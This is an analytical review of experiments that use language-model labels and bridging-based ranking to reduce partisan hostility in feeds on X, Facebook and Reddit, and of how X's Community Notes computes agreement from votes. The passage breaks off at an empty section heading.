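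| Opposition to bipartisanship | Resistance to working with the other party | 3 | Yes |
| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | 3 | No |
| Social distance | Resistance to personal contact with the other side | 3 | Yes |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Scepticism of facts that favour the other party | 3 | Yes |
| Total | | 20 of 24 | 4 of 8 |

The post doesn't support violence, but it gets a 2 for violence because the rule gives a 2 to any post with name-calling or emotion. The rule for undemocratic candidates doesn't cover an angry post that backs no such candidate, so the table gives the post the minimum score for that item. The lowest possible total is 8, but the post would still score about 15 without the insults and the call to stop cooperating. The yes-or-no version drops the emotion factor, which makes it much fairer to people who are angry for a good reason.

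### Does the model score posts as people do?

Two of the researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts by hand. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Their alpha on the total score was 0.90. The alpha between GPT-4's ratings and theirs was 0.78 on 200 posts that the team had not used to refine the prompts.

Agreement varied much more across individual components. GPT-4 reached 0.81 on partisan animosity but only 0.32 on support for undemocratic candidates and −0.09 on support for undemocratic practices. The researchers had given 99 percent of the posts the lowest score on both of the last two components. On undemocratic practices, GPT-4 matched them for only 72.5 percent of posts, so it must have found some support in about a quarter of the posts where they found none. Jia and colleagues attribute the poor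 results to how rare such posts were. Another possible cause is that GPT-4 followed the rule about name-calling and emotion more literally than the people who wrote it.

These errors had little effect on the order of the feed because the other six components vary more and largely determine the total. They would matter a great deal if a platform told an author that it had demoted their post for supporting undemocratic practices.

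### What happened in a mock feed

In March 2023, Jia and colleagues assigned 1,380 American partisans to read one of six versions of a mock feed with 60 political posts, or no feed. The participants then rated the opposing party on a feeling thermometer. People whose feed put high-scoring posts at the bottom were 5.0 degrees less hostile than those whose feed ranked posts by likes, comments and shares. Replacing high-scoring posts with others reduced hostility by 4.5 degrees.

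But a chronological feed reduced hostility just as well, by 4.8 degrees, and people who saw no feed were 8.1 degrees less hostile. The experiment is therefore better evidence against sorting political posts by engagement than for scoring them on democratic values. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this but note that platforms may want more control than a chronological feed allows.

A second experiment with 558 people tested whether GPT-4's scores could replace the researchers' own. The model was an adequate substitute for at least this purpose, since hostility fell by 5.5 degrees with its scores and by 5.9 with the researchers'.

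### Ten days on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues applied the method to people's own feeds in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025). An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method in detail. The researchers did not need X's cooperation because participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the For You feed before it appeared on screen.

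X sent the extension about 35 posts at a time. A small classifier picked out the political ones, and GPT-3.5 answered the eight yes-or-no questions about each. Any post with at least four yeses counted as expressing "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity". Before the researchers changed the feeds, about a third of the political posts that participants viewed met this standard. These made up roughly a tenth of all the posts they viewed.

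The 1,256 people who completed the study took part in one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. Everyone used an unaltered feed for three days. The extension then changed the treatment groups' feeds for seven days.

In the first experiment, with 727 people, it demoted the flagged posts:

places moved down = position in the feed × number of yeses × 10

If the invented post had been fifth in the feed, it would have moved down 5 × 4 × 10 = 200 places. The median participant viewed 94 posts a day, so few would have scrolled far enough to see it. A post in first place would have moved down only 40. Overall, the treatment group saw 91 percent fewer flagged posts than the control group.

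In the second experiment, with 529 people, the extension inserted flagged posts at random positions. These came from the highest-scoring posts that X had recently shown to other participants with the same political leaning. The treatment group saw 23 percent more flagged posts than its control group.

The table shows effects relative to the control groups, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. All scales run from 0 to 100. Participants answered some questions inside the feed, in surveys designed to look like posts.

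| Outcome | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the opposing party, day after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the opposing party, in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

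The intervals in the first row almost reach zero, so either result alone would be fairly weak evidence. The results are more convincing together because two separate experiments moved people's ratings in opposite directions by about the same amount.

That similarity is a little surprising, since the extension demoted an average of 85 posts per person per day but inserted only 11. The inserted posts were among the most hostile available, so each may have had a larger effect. The intervals are also wide enough that the true effects could be quite different from each other.

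A change of 2 degrees is about 0.1 standard deviations if ratings vary as much as they did in Jia and colleagues' first experiment. Piccardi and colleagues compare it with about three years of change in how American partisans feel about each other. That comparison makes the effect sound more lasting than the evidence supports, because the last measurement was taken the day after the experiment ended. The changes in anger and sadness were no longer detectable in that final survey, and the treatments never detectably affected how calm or excited people felt.

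The treatments also did not significantly change any of the other seven attitudes once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Jia and colleagues had likewise found no effect on support for undemocratic practices. The evidence so far suggests that this kind of re-ranking changes how people feel about the other party, which is worthwhile but a smaller achievement than strengthening their commitment to democracy.

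### Engagement and other limits

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on visits, time spent, likes, reposts or replies, and they suggest that any true effect is small. But people who saw fewer flagged posts averaged 42.2 minutes a day on X, compared with 46.8 in the control group. That 10 percent difference could easily be due to chance, especially since people who were shown more flagged posts also spent less time on X than their own control group. Still, an experiment of this size can't rule out a loss several times larger than the rise of about 2 percent in time spent that LinkedIn reported as a success for its new ranker.

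Other data suggest platforms might not lose much. Users liked political posts more often than other posts, but they liked flagged political posts less often than unflagged ones (4.6 percent compared with 5.2 percent).

The participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer. About a quarter of the people screened were ineligible because their feeds had too little political content. During the study, in the summer of 2024, Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race and a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump (Northeastern Global News, *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power*). The effect might be smaller in a quieter year, but it may last, since Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, found a reduction of similar size in a six-month experiment on three platforms.

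The labels are another weak point. Piccardi and colleagues checked their classifier for political posts against 300 posts labelled by people, and it performed well. For the eight questions, the 2024 version relies on Jia and colleagues' validation, which used longer prompts, a different scale and Facebook posts. On the total score, GPT-3.5 agreed with people about as well as GPT-4 did, but its agreement was no better than chance on support for undemocratic practices and barely better than chance on support for undemocratic candidates. Current models would probably do better, but the experiment is still stronger evidence about the whole set of flagged posts than about any one component.

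The people who wrote the posts did not know about the experiment, so they had no reason to adapt. If X adopted the same rule, people who wanted a larger audience could learn to express contempt in ways that get only three yeses.

### Choosing from 78 values

Reducing partisan hostility is only one possible aim. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that lets people re-rank X by any of 78 values. To choose these, they began with 145 values from six published lists, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs and a study of what Reddit users want from their communities. They dropped values that a single post cannot express, such as diversity of content, and merged those that usually appeared in the same posts.

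GPT-4o Mini rates how strongly a post expresses each value the user has chosen, from 0 to 2. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, with negative weights for values they want to see less. The extension then adds up the results:

score = sum over chosen values of (strength in the post × user's weight)

This is the same weighted sum that platforms use, with values in place of predicted clicks, so a high rating on one value can make up for a zero on another. Suppose a user gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and cheerfulness 0.5. A careful report on a flood, rated 2 for accuracy and 0 for cheerfulness, scores 1.6. A joke rated 0 for accuracy and 2 for cheerfulness scores 1.0. If the user then adds humour and imagination at 0.5 each, and the joke rates 2 and 1 on those, its score rises to 2.5 and it ranks above the report. The user still gives accuracy more weight than any other single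 value, but has unintentionally given more weight in total to three values that overlap.

Merging similar values reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because Kolluri and colleagues merged only pairs with a correlation of at least 0.6. They leave conflicting values to future work. One option would be to set minimum scores, so that a post rated 0 for accuracy couldn't rank highly however funny it was. Someone would then have to decide which values get a minimum.

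In a study with 257 people, the values participants chose depended on which ones they were offered. Participants who had only one of the six lists gave "equality" an average weight of 0.50, while those with the full library gave it 0.07, possibly because they preferred more specific values such as tolerance and compassion. The weight for "adherence to norms" was about zero with the single list and −0.30 with the full library. Whoever compiles the library therefore has some influence over the result, even when users set every weight themselves.

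The labels are also open to dispute. On a sample of 12 values, the model agreed 81 percent of the time with the average of five human raters about whether a value was present. Its ratings were closer to that average than a typical individual's were. This is good performance if the average is the right target, but *Whose Values?* (2025) questions that assumption. It points out that people disagree about which values a post expresses, and develops methods to predict how a particular person would see it.

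*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to Alexandria that ranks posts by basic human values. Users can set each value's weight themselves or let the system learn it. Learning the weights saves users effort, but if a platform learned them from clicks, it would be ranking by engagement again.

Letting individuals choose their own weights also does little to prevent harm to others. Someone who enjoys contempt for the other party can ask for more of it. Kolluri and colleagues warn of a "values-based filter bubble", because people's values correlate with their politics. A platform that wants to reduce partisan hostility across society would have to set at least some of the weights itself.

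### Who writes the definition?

Whoever defines "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity" decides which political speech fewer people see. The definition used on X was broad. A post that combines animosity, social distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of facts, which tended to appear together, can be demoted even if it doesn't support violence or any undemocratic practice. The question given to the model about biased evaluation also included the statement that such posts may "discuss a controversial issue with a certain political stance", which describes most political argument.

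The definition is arguably too narrow as well, because every yes counts equally. A calm proposal to close polling stations in the other party's strongholds might get only one or two yeses and keep its place, while the angry post about the hospital would move down 200 places. If the aim is to protect democracy, the proposal should move down further than the angry post. A platform could fix this by giving more weight to support for violence and for undemocratic practices, but both are rare, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were poor at recognising support for undemocratic practices.

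Jia and colleagues accept that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice and that protest is a critical part of politics, so they propose balancing several values instead of pursuing one. That seems right in principle, though Alexandria shows that balancing values requires further choices that are just as open to dispute.

One reply to the objection is that the definition is public and testable. Piccardi and colleagues printed all eight prompts, the extension is open source, and the data and analysis code for *Reranking partisan animosity* are available. A critic can run the prompts on any set of posts and show where they go wrong. This is an advantage over a ranker trained on clicks, but it depends on the operator publishing the prompts, and X keeps those for its Grok labeller secret. The same labels can also be used to make people colder towards the other party, as the second experiment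 showed.

Defenders can also point out that the effect did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. This is encouraging, but only 425 of the participants were Republicans, spread across four groups, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The finding also covers only the effect on readers, while the objection is mostly about authors. The model flagged 34 percent of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29 percent in Democrats'. Republicans' feeds may simply have contained more hostility, or the model may have judged similar posts differently. Researchers could find out by swapping the party names in many posts and checking whether the scores change.

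The best reply is that ranking by engagement is also a choice, and it affects how much hostility people see even if the platform declines to define hostility. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a survey of Twitter users in which posts chosen by the platform's algorithm expressed more hostility towards the other side than posts in a chronological feed, by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political posts, the algorithm amplified anger by 0.75 standard deviations.

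A chronological feed would avoid judging anyone's speech, and in the mock feed it reduced hostility just as much. But on X, Gauthier and colleagues found that whether people spent seven weeks on the chronological or the algorithmic feed made no detectable difference to affective polarization. Demoting hostile posts may therefore have an effect that chronological order does not, although the two experiments were a year apart and nobody has directly compared the two approaches on real feeds.

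Chenyan Jia, who co-led the X experiment, told Northeastern Global News that the team chose not to remove any posts because of possible "censorship concerns". The distinction between demotion and removal matters less to an author when exposure falls by 91 percent. It may matter to readers, but in the mock feed they seemed to object to seeing the intervention. Participants felt a greater threat to their freedom of speech when the feed hid posts behind content warnings than when it demoted or replaced them. On X, about three quarters of participants noticed no effect from the extension, so user complaints are a poor safeguard against a bad definition. A platform that demotes posts in this way should publish its prompts and tell authors when it has applied them.

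## Five alternative rankings tested on 9,386 people

A platform can also try to reduce hostility through bridging-based ranking, which favours posts approved of by people who usually disagree with each other. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested several versions of this idea, along with other changes, on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 US election. Together they slightly reduced affective polarization. The experiment was too small to show which version works best, or whether general-purpose language models are worse at evaluating posts than simpler tools.

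### Why reward agreement?

Aviv Ovadya (2022) argues in *Bridging-Based Ranking* that ranking affects what people write. Attention brings money, status and votes, so politicians, journalists and entertainers learn to produce whatever ranks highly. A ranker trained on engagement tends to favor attacks. Under bridging-based ranking, authors need approval from both sides, so they gain nothing by insulting one of them. This should lead people to write fewer hostile posts, as well as showing readers fewer of them.

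It may also affect readers directly. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes "surprising validation", in which someone sees a person they trust endorse an unexpected view and wonders whether to reconsider their own. Ovadya and Thorburn define the goal as more mutual understanding and trust across divides, which still leaves room for disagreement. They warn against just showing people more posts from the other side, because some research suggests that this makes relations worse.

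The table gives invented figures for three posts, each shown to equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

| Post | Democrats who like it | Republicans who like it | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Republican politicians | 50% | 2% | 26% | 2% |
| Detailed plan to shorten hospital waits | 30% | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Puppy video | 24% | 24% | 24% | 24% |

Sorting by average likes puts the attack first. Sorting by the lower figure puts it last, as Ovadya intended, but also puts the puppy above the hospital plan.

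Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge this problem. It can also happen within politics. ICIP's *Bridging Algorithms as Practical Tools for Depolarisation* notes that people agree more easily on platitudes about a harmonious future than on the precise clauses of a peace agreement, so ranking by shared approval can put the vaguest statements at the top. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues, in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, found a related effect in data on 70 million links shared on Facebook. A simple form of bridging raised the quality of the top sources but could push down links about controversial topics. They suggest taking topic into account, which could mean comparing posts about abortion only with other posts about abortion.

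Bridging differs from majority rule, since a view held by everyone in a 60 percent majority and nobody else would score zero. But a small group with few sympathisers on either side would also rank low, and so might a protest movement that one side dislikes. Ovadya and Thorburn note that the ranker could promote prejudice against a minority if left and right share it.

Ovadya replies to such objections that no ranking is neutral. Even a chronological feed rewards whoever posts most. He would let citizens' assemblies of randomly selected members of the public decide what a large platform should reward. But the lack of a neutral option doesn't show that bridging is the better choice.

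Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) write that nobody has yet defined bridging in a fully rigorous way. X's Community Notes computes agreement from users' votes, but the rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge used other evidence, and some did not measure agreement at all.

### From competition to experiment

The challenge began as a contest for researchers, with $60,000 in prize money according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It received 21 entries, and a panel of academic judges chose eight finalists. The organisers tested three of them, since the number depended on how many participants they could recruit. They added two rankings of their own choice, built on classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that partly funded those two. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* puts the whole project's cost at almost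 a million dollars.

Stray and colleagues changed people's feeds with a browser extension, as Piccardi and colleagues had done on X. When a participant opened a feed in Chrome on a computer, the extension sent the text of the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server. The server could reorder, remove or add posts, but it left advertisements and posts without text in place. It returned every feed after half a second, including the control group's, so differences in speed couldn't affect the results. That time limit is probably why the arms that used GPT models had the models judge posts in advance.

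The researchers randomly assigned one seventh of participants to each of the five rankings, or arms, and two sevenths to a control group that kept the platforms' own order. (The arm sizes in the paper add up to 9,709 because they include everyone whose extension sent data. Of these, 9,386 had also completed the first survey.)

Everyone kept an unaltered feed for at least two weeks after signing up. The two Jigsaw arms then began on 6 September 2024. The other three began on X and Reddit on 5 or 6 October and on Facebook on 21 October. The researchers started removing the extension in February 2025.

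Participants answered surveys when they joined, in the week before the election, and in January before the inauguration. The paper describes a six-month experiment, but when the last survey began, the Jigsaw arms had run for about four months and the other arms for just over three (less than three on Facebook).

Feelings between parties can change during an election campaign whatever people see online. The researchers therefore compared changes over time:

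effect = change in the treated group − change in the control group

If the gap between feelings towards the two parties grew from 40 to 42 degrees in the control group and from 40 to 40.5 in a treated group, the estimated effect would be 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 degrees.

Before seeing the results, the team publicly registered its main analysis in *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024). The primary outcomes include mental health, support for partisan violence and affective polarization. The team planned to pool all five arms and compare them with the control group, then report each arm separately. Pooling shows more precisely whether changes of this kind help, but the result is an average over quite different rankings.

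### What judged the posts in each arm

| Arm | Change to the feed | What did the judging |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Reorders posts and comments | Jigsaw classifiers for six constructive qualities |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Reorders posts and comments | The same six, plus nine classifiers for hostile or manipulative qualities |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political 20% of posts | GPT-4o |
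| Diverse Approval | Replaces posts on political and social issues | GPT-4o mini |
| Add News | Adds news, up to 15% of a user's daily posts | A list of 95 reliable outlets |

The first two arms use Jigsaw's Perspective API, a service that websites use to score comments for toxicity. Its newer classifiers score comments for constructive qualities, such as compassion. Google built them by training a version of its language model PaLM 2 on people's ratings of 11,973 comments. They work well on the task they were trained for. Given one comment that raters considered compassionate and one they did not, the compassion classifier scores the compassionate one higher 91 percent of the time.

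Uprank Bridging sorts by the average score for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The second arm subtracts two penalties:

score = B − ½P − ½T

B is the same average. P covers fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined score for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. T covers toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity.

Suppose a nurse posts an angry, personal account of a hospital closure. Her post scores 0.40 on B, 0.50 on P and 0.30 on T, while a notice about bus times scores 0.15 on B and zero on the rest. Uprank Bridging ranks the nurse's post first. The second arm's penalties reduce her score to 0.40 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0, so the bus notice ranks first instead. The second arm can therefore demote justified anger, as could ranking against partisan hostility.

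Both arms reward a way of writing that the researchers associate with good conversations, without checking whether people on both sides approve of a post. This is a looser idea than bridging-based ranking as Ovadya first described it. The feed still changed a lot, with posts moving an average of about 30 percent of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

For Challenging Stereotypes, GPT-4o searched posts from several hundred preselected sources for ones that defied political expectations. The prompt's examples include Texas producing more solar energy than California and a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician. GPT-4o also rated each post for sarcasm, conspiracy thinking, outrage and other qualities, and the researchers discarded posts that crossed set thresholds. A smaller classifier identified the political posts in each user's feed, and the server replaced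 them with GPT-4o's selections, alternating between liberal and conservative ones. When those ran out, users received posts they would probably disagree with from sources they usually agreed with, or the reverse.

Diverse Approval, which Thorburn helped build, comes closest to the original proposal. GPT-4o mini predicted, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post needed at least 3 from both, and the lower score determined its priority, much as in the last column of the puppy example. The server replaced political posts with other political posts, so bridging could not reduce the amount of politics in the feed. But no actual Republicans or Democrats rated the posts, and the researchers did not systematically check the model's predictions, which may reflect stereotypes of each side.

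For Add News, the researchers used ratings from NewsGuard and Ad Fontes to choose reliable news outlets. A quarter of the posts came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. The researchers used a small language model to match the news to topics each user had been seeing, but not to judge its quality or politics.

Where these arms used language models, the models only labelled posts, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a model ordered a whole feed from a written instruction.

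### A small drop in polarization

Across the five arms, the index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations relative to the control group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.004 to 0.05. The index combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. If scores follow a bell curve, about 51 percent of people with altered feeds would be less polarized than the average person in the control group.

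On the thermometer alone, the gap between feelings towards the two parties averaged about 40 degrees and shrank by 1.48 degrees. This estimate is less certain than the one for the index and just misses the usual 5 percent threshold for significance.

Stray and colleagues compare this 1.48-degree change with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found on X. The earlier figure covers only warmth towards the opposing party, while the 1.48 degrees also includes people becoming cooler towards their own. Warming towards the other party and cooling towards one's own each made up about half of the change in the index. If the thermometer change split the same way, warmth towards the opposing party rose by only about 0.7 degrees, a third of the effect Piccardi and colleagues found.

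People also reported trusting others in general slightly more, by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, knowledge of the news, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how much the other side supports it. The result on violence is useful because Ovadya and Thorburn cite an intervention that reduced partisan animosity but increased support for violence.

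With ten primary outcomes, some could look significant by chance. If none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. A strict correction for ten tests lowers the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. The drop in polarization, with a p-value of about 0.02, would not meet that threshold.

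There are still good reasons to think the drop is real. The team designed most of the arms to reduce polarization, so it is unlikely to have picked this outcome after seeing the results. Polarization fell in all five arms, although this is weaker evidence than it seems because they share a control group. Earlier experiments also found drops. In one, published in 2021, people who subscribed on Facebook to news outlets from the other political side became less polarized by about 0.03 standard deviations.

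### Did the GPT arms do worse?

The table shows each arm separately. The intervals come from the standard errors in the supplement, and the last two columns give changes in minutes per day.

| Arm | Polarization, in standard deviations (95% interval) | User experience, in standard deviations | Time on X | Time on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) | −0.025 | +0.15 | −0.30 |
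| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) | −0.016 | +0.48 | −0.37 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) | −0.064 | +0.36 | −0.46 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) | −0.010 | −0.51 | +0.06 |
| Add News | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) | −0.068 | +0.19 | −0.38 |

Only "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced polarization by a statistically significant amount. The two arms in which a GPT model judged political content did not, but the data don't support the conclusion that GPT models are poor judges of political posts.

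Each arm was too small to detect an effect of this size reliably. With a standard error of about 0.018, an arm needed an estimated drop of about 0.035 to be statistically significant. If every arm had truly reduced polarization by 0.027, each would have had about a one-in-three chance of a significant result. On average, 1.6 of the five arms would have had one, and in the experiment two did.

Comparing the arms with each other also shows no clear differences. The arms with the highest and lowest estimates, Add News and Diverse Approval, differ by 0.033, with a 95 percent interval of about −0.007 to 0.073 after allowing for the shared control group. The two GPT arms together did worse than the other three by 0.018, with an interval of about −0.008 to 0.044. Both intervals include zero. If all five rankings worked equally well, estimates as spread out as these would arise by chance about a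 third of the time. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* also reports that the experiment lacked the statistical power to distinguish between the arms.

Even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to the models, because the GPT arms started a month later than the Jigsaw arms and changed only the main feeds, while the Jigsaw arms also reordered comments. The GPT arms also had technical problems. Diverse Approval at first worked on x.com but not on the older twitter.com address. GPT-4o's labelling for Challenging Stereotypes broke down around 12 January, during the final survey, and users received older posts until the researchers fixed it on 28 January.

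A fairer test would give every arm the same pool of posts and the same rule for replacing them, and change only the judge. It would also need many more participants, because halving the standard error takes about four times as many. Recruiting enough people was already hard in this experiment.

The evidence for demoting hostile posts as well as promoting constructive ones is similarly uncertain. The ranking that did both had a larger estimated effect than the one that only promoted constructive posts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

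### Time spent and user experience

Stray and colleagues report that the altered feeds reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. They conclude that reducing polarization need not conflict with a business that depends on engagement.

These pooled figures appear to cover only the two Jigsaw arms. The supplement's separate estimate for those two arms combined matches the supposed average of all five to within 0.001 minutes on every platform. A simple average of the five arms' estimates would be −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X.

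The statistical model probably explains the match. It compares people who have reached the same day of the experiment on the same date, and it treats the control group as having started when the Jigsaw arms did. People in the three later arms therefore have almost nobody in the control group to be compared with, so they hardly affect the result. The separate estimates for each arm avoid this problem because the researchers reset the control group's start date for each one.

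The separate estimates vary widely. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic increased time on X by 0.48 minutes, about 16 percent of the average, while Diverse Approval reduced it by 0.51 minutes, or about 17 percent. The experiment shows that some alternative rankings can keep people on X longer. But the ranking closest to Ovadya's proposal reduced time on X, and most of the alternative rankings reduced time on Facebook. The researchers say they don't know why the platforms differ.

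Participants also answered questions about whether they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen content that was bad for the world. The combined score on these questions fell by 0.038 standard deviations. The p-value was about 0.002, so the evidence for this drop is stronger than the evidence for the drop in polarization, and the result would remain significant after the correction for ten tests.

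Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that posts contradicting people's expectations can be unpleasant, and that users may have wanted the posts that were replaced. The last explanation doesn't fit very well, because Add News only pushed other posts down without removing any, and Diverse Approval replaced political posts with almost no effect on experience.

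Add News also failed at its original purpose, since its users did no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic looks like the most promising of the five for a platform to try next. It reduced polarization nearly as much as Add News without a detectable loss in user experience, and needs no outside supply of posts.

### Who took part

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed the first survey. Only 5,700 people answered the survey before the election, and 3,739, or 22 percent of those who installed the extension, answered the last one.

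The one-week rule could not favour any ranking, because everyone still had an unaltered feed then. People in the treated and control groups were also about equally likely to answer later surveys, so the comparison between groups is probably fair. But those who stayed had agreed to let researchers record their feeds for months in return for about $10, and they may differ from the many who left.

About 62 percent of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The effect on polarization was about the same for them (−0.026) as for everyone else (−0.032), so a more balanced sample might not have changed the average much. The experiment offers no evidence about other countries.

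The results' dependence on X may matter more. Among participants who had not used X before their feeds changed, polarization fell by only 0.015 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. The small size of the drop could be due to chance, but it leaves open whether these rankings work for people who use only Facebook or Reddit.

The extension also did not work on phones, where most people use social media. Just over half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, yet the extension recorded an average of only about 9 minutes a day on the three platforms. The researchers changed only a small part of what many participants saw.

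### Could a platform achieve more?

Stray and colleagues argue that a small effect still matters. Affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades, so a drop of 1.5 degrees would undo about two and a half years of the increase. One-off interventions, such as a conversation or a quiz, reduce polarization by an average of 5.4 degrees, but researchers doubt that the effects last or that the interventions can reach enough people. A platform could apply a new ranking to all its users and leave it running.

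They also expect larger effects if a platform made the change itself. It could alter feeds on phones as well as computers. People who become less polarized may share fewer polarizing posts, which would in turn affect their friends. Politicians, journalists and influencers would also have a reason to write differently, which was Ovadya's main argument for bridging. They had no such incentive in the experiment, because almost all of their readers still had ordinary feeds.

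The point about phones is convincing, because the extension reached so little of people's social media use. The argument about authors could support either conclusion, since some would write more constructively while others would learn to phrase contempt as a compassionate personal story, or produce what Ovadya and Thorburn call "bridging-bait". The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own summary goes too far in calling the effects of an algorithmic change permanent, because participants answered the last survey while the extension was still altering their feeds.

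Some of the team have since taken the idea to Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents a feed called MySky as the culmination of work on the challenge and other projects. Its ranking takes into account whether a post seems constructive, and anger and strong disagreement can count as constructive, which should make the feed less bland. More than 60,000 people were using it by the end of August, according to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026). Those people chose the feed themselves, so it would take another randomised experiment to find out whether it makes anyone less polarised.

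## Community Notes: agreement computed from votes, and AI's part in it

X already runs a bridging system based on real votes, called Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note under the post only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. The system does not rank feeds, but it is the main working example of how a platform can compute agreement from votes. Notes that appear slow the spread of misleading posts, but most notes never appear. Since September 2025, language models have gone from writing none of the notes X shows to writing more than half, though people still do all the rating. Most of these AI-written notes come from six accounts that X runs.

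### From votes to a decision

Raters mark a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the system counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. It then looks for the numbers that best reproduce everyone's ratings with a formula that *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) sets out:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

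The system places each rater and note on a single axis using only the pattern of votes, without being given anyone's politics. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that in practice, negative positions correspond to left-leaning raters and positive ones to right-leaning raters. If a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the last term is positive and raises the predicted rating.

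X shows a note if its helpfulness term reaches 0.40. A note counts as unhelpful if the term is −0.08 or below. Notes in between stay at "Needs More Ratings", and ordinary users don't see them.

Here are two invented notes, each with 100 ratings.

| | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 0.80 |
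| Note B | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 0.80 |

Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient (so that term is zero), and viewpoints are −1 for the left and +1 for the right. Call the note's helpfulness h and its viewpoint v. For note A, the formula has to give 1 for the left and 0 for the right:

0.3 + h − v = 1 and 0.3 + h + v = 0, so h = 0.2 and v = −0.5

For note B, it has to give 0.8 for both:

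0.3 + h − v = 0.8 and 0.3 + h + v = 0.8, so h = 0.5 and v = 0

X would show note B but not note A, although 80 percent of raters found each one helpful. Note A's average was high only because four times as many people from the left voted on it as from the right. With 50 voters from each side, its average would have been 0.5.

The formula does not require both sides to find a note equally helpful. If 50 people from each side rated a note, and all of the left but only 60 percent of the right found it helpful, its helpfulness would also be 0.5. The formula is more lenient than the "Diverse Approval" ranking, which used the lower of its two predicted scores. X has other checks. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of seven months of data by the think tank R Street Institute, describes one that holds back notes whose early support is sharply one-sided.

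The system also penalises notes with few ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the penalty works like adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. For a note with no political lean, this gives approximately

helpfulness = n × d / (n + 9)

where n is the number of ratings and d is the helpfulness the note would have without the penalty. Note B has a d of 0.5, so with 100 ratings it scores 0.46 and X still shows it. With 20 ratings it would score 0.34 and stay hidden. It needs 36 to reach 0.40, while a note that everyone found helpful (d = 0.7) would need only 12.

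This stops a handful of voters from deciding what everyone sees. But *Needs More Ratings* points out that an extra favourable vote from someone on the note's own side can even lower its helpfulness score, because the system then attributes more of the note's support to viewpoint.

The single axis is another simplification. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X keeps it "to avoid overfitting" and expects to add more dimensions as the data grow. Until then, the system may miss disagreements that don't follow the main political divide, such as those between two countries or two religions.

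### What the notes achieve

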